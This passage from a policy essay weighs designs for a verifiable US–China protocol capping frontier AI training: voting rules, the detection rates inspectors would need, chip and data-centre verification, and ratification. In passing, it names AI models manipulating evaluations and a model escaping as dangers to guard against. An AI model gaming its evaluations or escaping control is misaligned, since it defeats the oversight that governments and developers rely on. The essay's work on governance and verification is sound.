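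They would also have to decide whether computing capacity counts towards the country where it is located or the country of its owner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power. Some of their data centres are in other countries, so a data centre in the Gulf full of American-owned chips could count towards either country's share. Worse, a country could gain votes by building more data centres, which the protocol should not encourage. Fixing the shares at a past date would remove that incentive but make the American advantage permanent.

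Population would be a better measure of who is affected. But it would give the United States about 4% of the vote and China about 17%, and the US government would reject that split.

A rule like Montreal's current one seems more promising. The United States and China would form one group and the other 191 states a second, and a cap would need a majority in each. A majority of two is two, so the United States and China would each have a veto. Any 96 of the other states could also block a cap, which would let poorer states bargain, perhaps for help securing hospital computers. This rule would give two governments far more power than their populations justify, but neither is likely to join without it.

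A veto does less harm if the protocol starts from a cautious position. If the first cap expires after two years and renewing it requires unanimous consent, one country can restart the race by refusing. If the cap stays in force until all members agree to raise it, a country that wants more caution can use its veto to keep it in place. The 1991 agreement that bans mining in Antarctica has a similar rule. Until 2048, the voting states can lift the ban only if all of them agree.

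### How good inspection must be

Inspectors need to catch only enough violations that a country expects to do worse by cheating than by complying. In the earlier game between the United States and China, each country gets −2 if both restrain their developers and −20 if both race. If x, the advantage of racing alone, is 20, a country that cheats while the other complies gets −15 + 20 = 5.

Now suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and both countries then race. The cheat can expect

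5(1 − d) − 20d = 5 − 25d.

Complying is better when 5 − 25d is less than −2, so the chance of detection, d, must be more than 28%. An inspectorate that missed seven violations in ten could therefore still deter them.

The required detection rate rises with the prize, however. In general it is (x − 13)/(x + 5), which comes to 60% when x is 40 and 83% when x is 100. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, argues that breaking a pact on superintelligence could bring a tremendous advantage, and wants states to agree publicly to punish a cheat by more than it gained. With x at 100 and detection stuck at 28%, the extra penalty would have to be about 206, or twice the loss from a catastrophe in this game. No trade sanction is that severe. If governments think the prize is enormous, they need much better inspection as well as threats of punishment.

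The model leaves out several complications. Inspectors may catch a cheating country only after it has gained months of progress, and it would keep what it learned. They may also accuse an honest country by mistake. If that happened 10% of the time and both countries then raced, complying would be worth −3.8 and the chance of detection would have to exceed 35%. A company might also break the limit without its government knowing. And even good inspection only turns the game into a stag hunt, in which a country does best to comply if it expects the other to comply.

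### What inspectors can check

Newly made chips are the easiest thing to count, because almost all the leading ones come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between six and 59 for each type of controlled nuclear equipment.

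The chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites another estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. These chips are hidden mainly from Washington, and Beijing may know where many of them are. An agreement could let China declare them without penalty, which would help inspectors more than further prosecutions would.

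Trade records can show inspectors where to look for smuggled chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. A mismatch like this gives inspectors a good reason to ask questions, though it doesn't prove smuggling.

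Chips can also help prove where they are. A trusted computer sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. A slow reply proves little, since the owner could have delayed it. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a study from CSET at Georgetown University, assesses such methods for enforcing export controls. A protocol would need to verify more than location, because a chip in a declared building can still do forbidden work.

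Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. But *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the sixty or so largest, including some still under construction, have computing capacity equal to only 27% of what the world has deployed. Inspecting only those sites would miss most AI chips.

Inspectors could compare a data centre's declared work with its power use and the traffic between its chips. Belfield also describes sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors would learn whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, a limit roughly like that of the missile X-rays at Votkinsk.

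Some things may be impossible to check this way. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of practice answers, so to an inspector the training looks much like serving customers. Inspectors also can't see a better algorithm in a researcher's head or find every copy of a stolen model. To tell how capable a company's models are, they would have to look inside the company, and Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. It adds that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. An achievable agreement would therefore probably begin with chips and electricity, and leave each country's own evaluators to assess its models.

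### Three designs

The strictest of three recent proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold for the EU's strictest duties. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could admit other powerful states later.

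Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. They also think a two-country pact would fail within a couple of years unless others joined, since another country would catch up. But two governments would control the agreement, and other countries would be threatened with sanctions if they stayed out. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this reflects geopolitical realities, but pointing to who holds power doesn't show that the arrangement is legitimate.

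Their cap would also be very hard to verify. At typical efficiency, a thousand H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and smugglers may have taken several hundred times that many into China. The proposal therefore forbids anyone to keep more than 16 such chips outside monitored buildings. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the cap, but inspectors would have to find collections of hardware worth only $500,000. The proposal also restricts research on algorithms, because better methods would let developers do more with less computing. Scher and colleagues concede that further advances could weaken the plan and that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it.

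Belfield's plan gives most of the decisions to the United States and its allies. National regulators would examine large training runs and might eventually approve them in advance. An international agency would certify the regulators, and only countries with certified rules could import the best chips. The allies and their companies would pool frontier training in a joint project. Belfield thinks this would be more legitimate than a project led by a single company or country. It probably would be, but China would have to accept rules written by its rivals while those rivals built the most capable models together. Belfield puts agreements with adversaries last, after the project has absorbed the remaining frontier efforts, so China would have the least influence while the rules were being written.

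Wagman wants governments to agree on when AI development must slow down rather than on how fast it should go. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more skilful attempts to manipulate evaluations, or unusual jumps in computing use. When those signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified work. Governments would not have to agree about surveillance, censorship or the purpose of advanced AI.

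| Design | Who decides | China's part | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A council of the US and China, later perhaps others | Equal founder | Needs almost complete control of chips |
| Belfield | National regulators and an international agency, with the US and allies running the project | Gets chips if it follows the rules | China has little reason to accept |
| Wagman | Governments choose the signs, then experts judge whether they have appeared | Equal party | The evidence is mostly inside companies |

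Wagman's design is the easiest to start, but it moves much of the power to whoever reads the warning signs. METR had to leave out most of its best evidence on how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and a Chinese expert would probably see even less. A panel with equal numbers from both countries might also deadlock. The protocol could require the brake unless both sides agree it isn't needed, but each side would then have to trust the other not to slow its rival with false alarms.

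Citizens have no direct part in any of the three. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes a Global AI Assembly, in which citizens chosen by lot would set the limits and experts would turn them into standards. No single powerful state could block a decision. One Project says the assembly could work without China by relying on the democracies that control the chip supply. It compares this with the IAEA, which did not need Soviet agreement on every point, but the Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA. The assembly could better claim to speak for the Kenyan farmer than a council of two could, but it would be much less likely to make a Chinese developer stop. It might do more good as part of another design, by recommending how much risk to accept when setting the warning signs.

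Governments could begin with a much smaller step than any of these. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours, and argues that states nearly always start with narrow, practical measures. The United States and China already have a channel for such reports. According to Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, it is for now an open line between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff. Twenty engineers from each country, meeting monthly, would improve the channel at little cost and could later interpret the warning signs that Wagman describes.

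### Consent at home

A president can sign a protocol, but a signature alone gives it a weak mandate. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. The 1987 missile treaty passed by 93 to 5, but in 1999 a treaty banning nuclear tests got only 48 votes, with 51 against. The two-thirds rule makes an approved treaty hard to dismiss as one party's policy. However, senators from the 17 least populous states, home to about 7% of Americans, could in theory block an agreement that the rest of the world had accepted.

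Congress could instead approve the protocol by ordinary majorities in both chambers, as it did with one of the missile agreements of 1972. This would give the House a vote, which it doesn't have on treaties, and would still give the protocol far more authority than a president's promise. It may also be easier to achieve than a treaty, since neither party is likely to have 67 senators. Either way, Congress would have to pass a law letting inspectors into private buildings, because the Constitution protects companies from unreasonable searches.

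In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, though its approval would not show what the public wanted. In Kenya, parliament must approve most treaties, so the farmer in the release case would then have a representative who could vote on the danger. That vote would matter much more if Kenya also had a vote within the protocol.

Legislators can't ratify a new cap every few months. The Montreal Protocol allows members to tighten existing limits without fresh ratification, and countries that voted no are still bound. An AI protocol will need something similar, but a mandate to "tighten as necessary" would give negotiators almost unlimited power over an industry. Legislatures could approve a range, for example any cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, and require a new vote for anything outside it. They could also require the whole arrangement to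 be reapproved after five years.

Governments may not act until something goes badly wrong. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) begins a scenario for a verified slowdown after a "warning shot", an incident alarming enough to change what governments will accept. If governments agree only after such an incident, negotiators will have little time to work out voting rules, so it would be sensible to have a draft ready.

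### What companies should do

Companies could advise the states that write the protocol, sign it alongside them, or simply obey it. They should certainly advise, because inspectors need to know how developers train models, and developers know which checks would expose trade secrets for no benefit. The American chemical industry helped negotiators with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, opened plants for trial inspections and then supported ratification. Wagman similarly wants expert panels with members from the public and private sectors. Those members should not help judge their own employer or its competitors, and the panels should publish the advice companies give them.

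Letting companies sign the protocol is harder to justify. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that a voluntary commitment between the White House and leading developers is in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the President's accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. A company's signature would have the same fault if the company could withdraw it. It would also suggest that the company was a state's equal, with a right to approve the rules that bind it.

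Giving companies votes has one respectable precedent, the International Labour Organization. Each country sends four delegates, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each can vote separately. But an employers' delegate speaks for thousands of firms, and a workers' delegate is there to represent the opposing side. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and no comparable delegate would represent the people who bear the risk.

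National law should therefore require developers to obey the protocol, whether or not they helped write it. They also need some protection from it. A company that thinks an inspector has misread its records should be able to ask a court or an independent panel for a quick ruling, and inspectors who leak its secrets should face prosecution. The training run should normally stay paused during an appeal, because a developer can resume it later but can't recall a model that has escaped.
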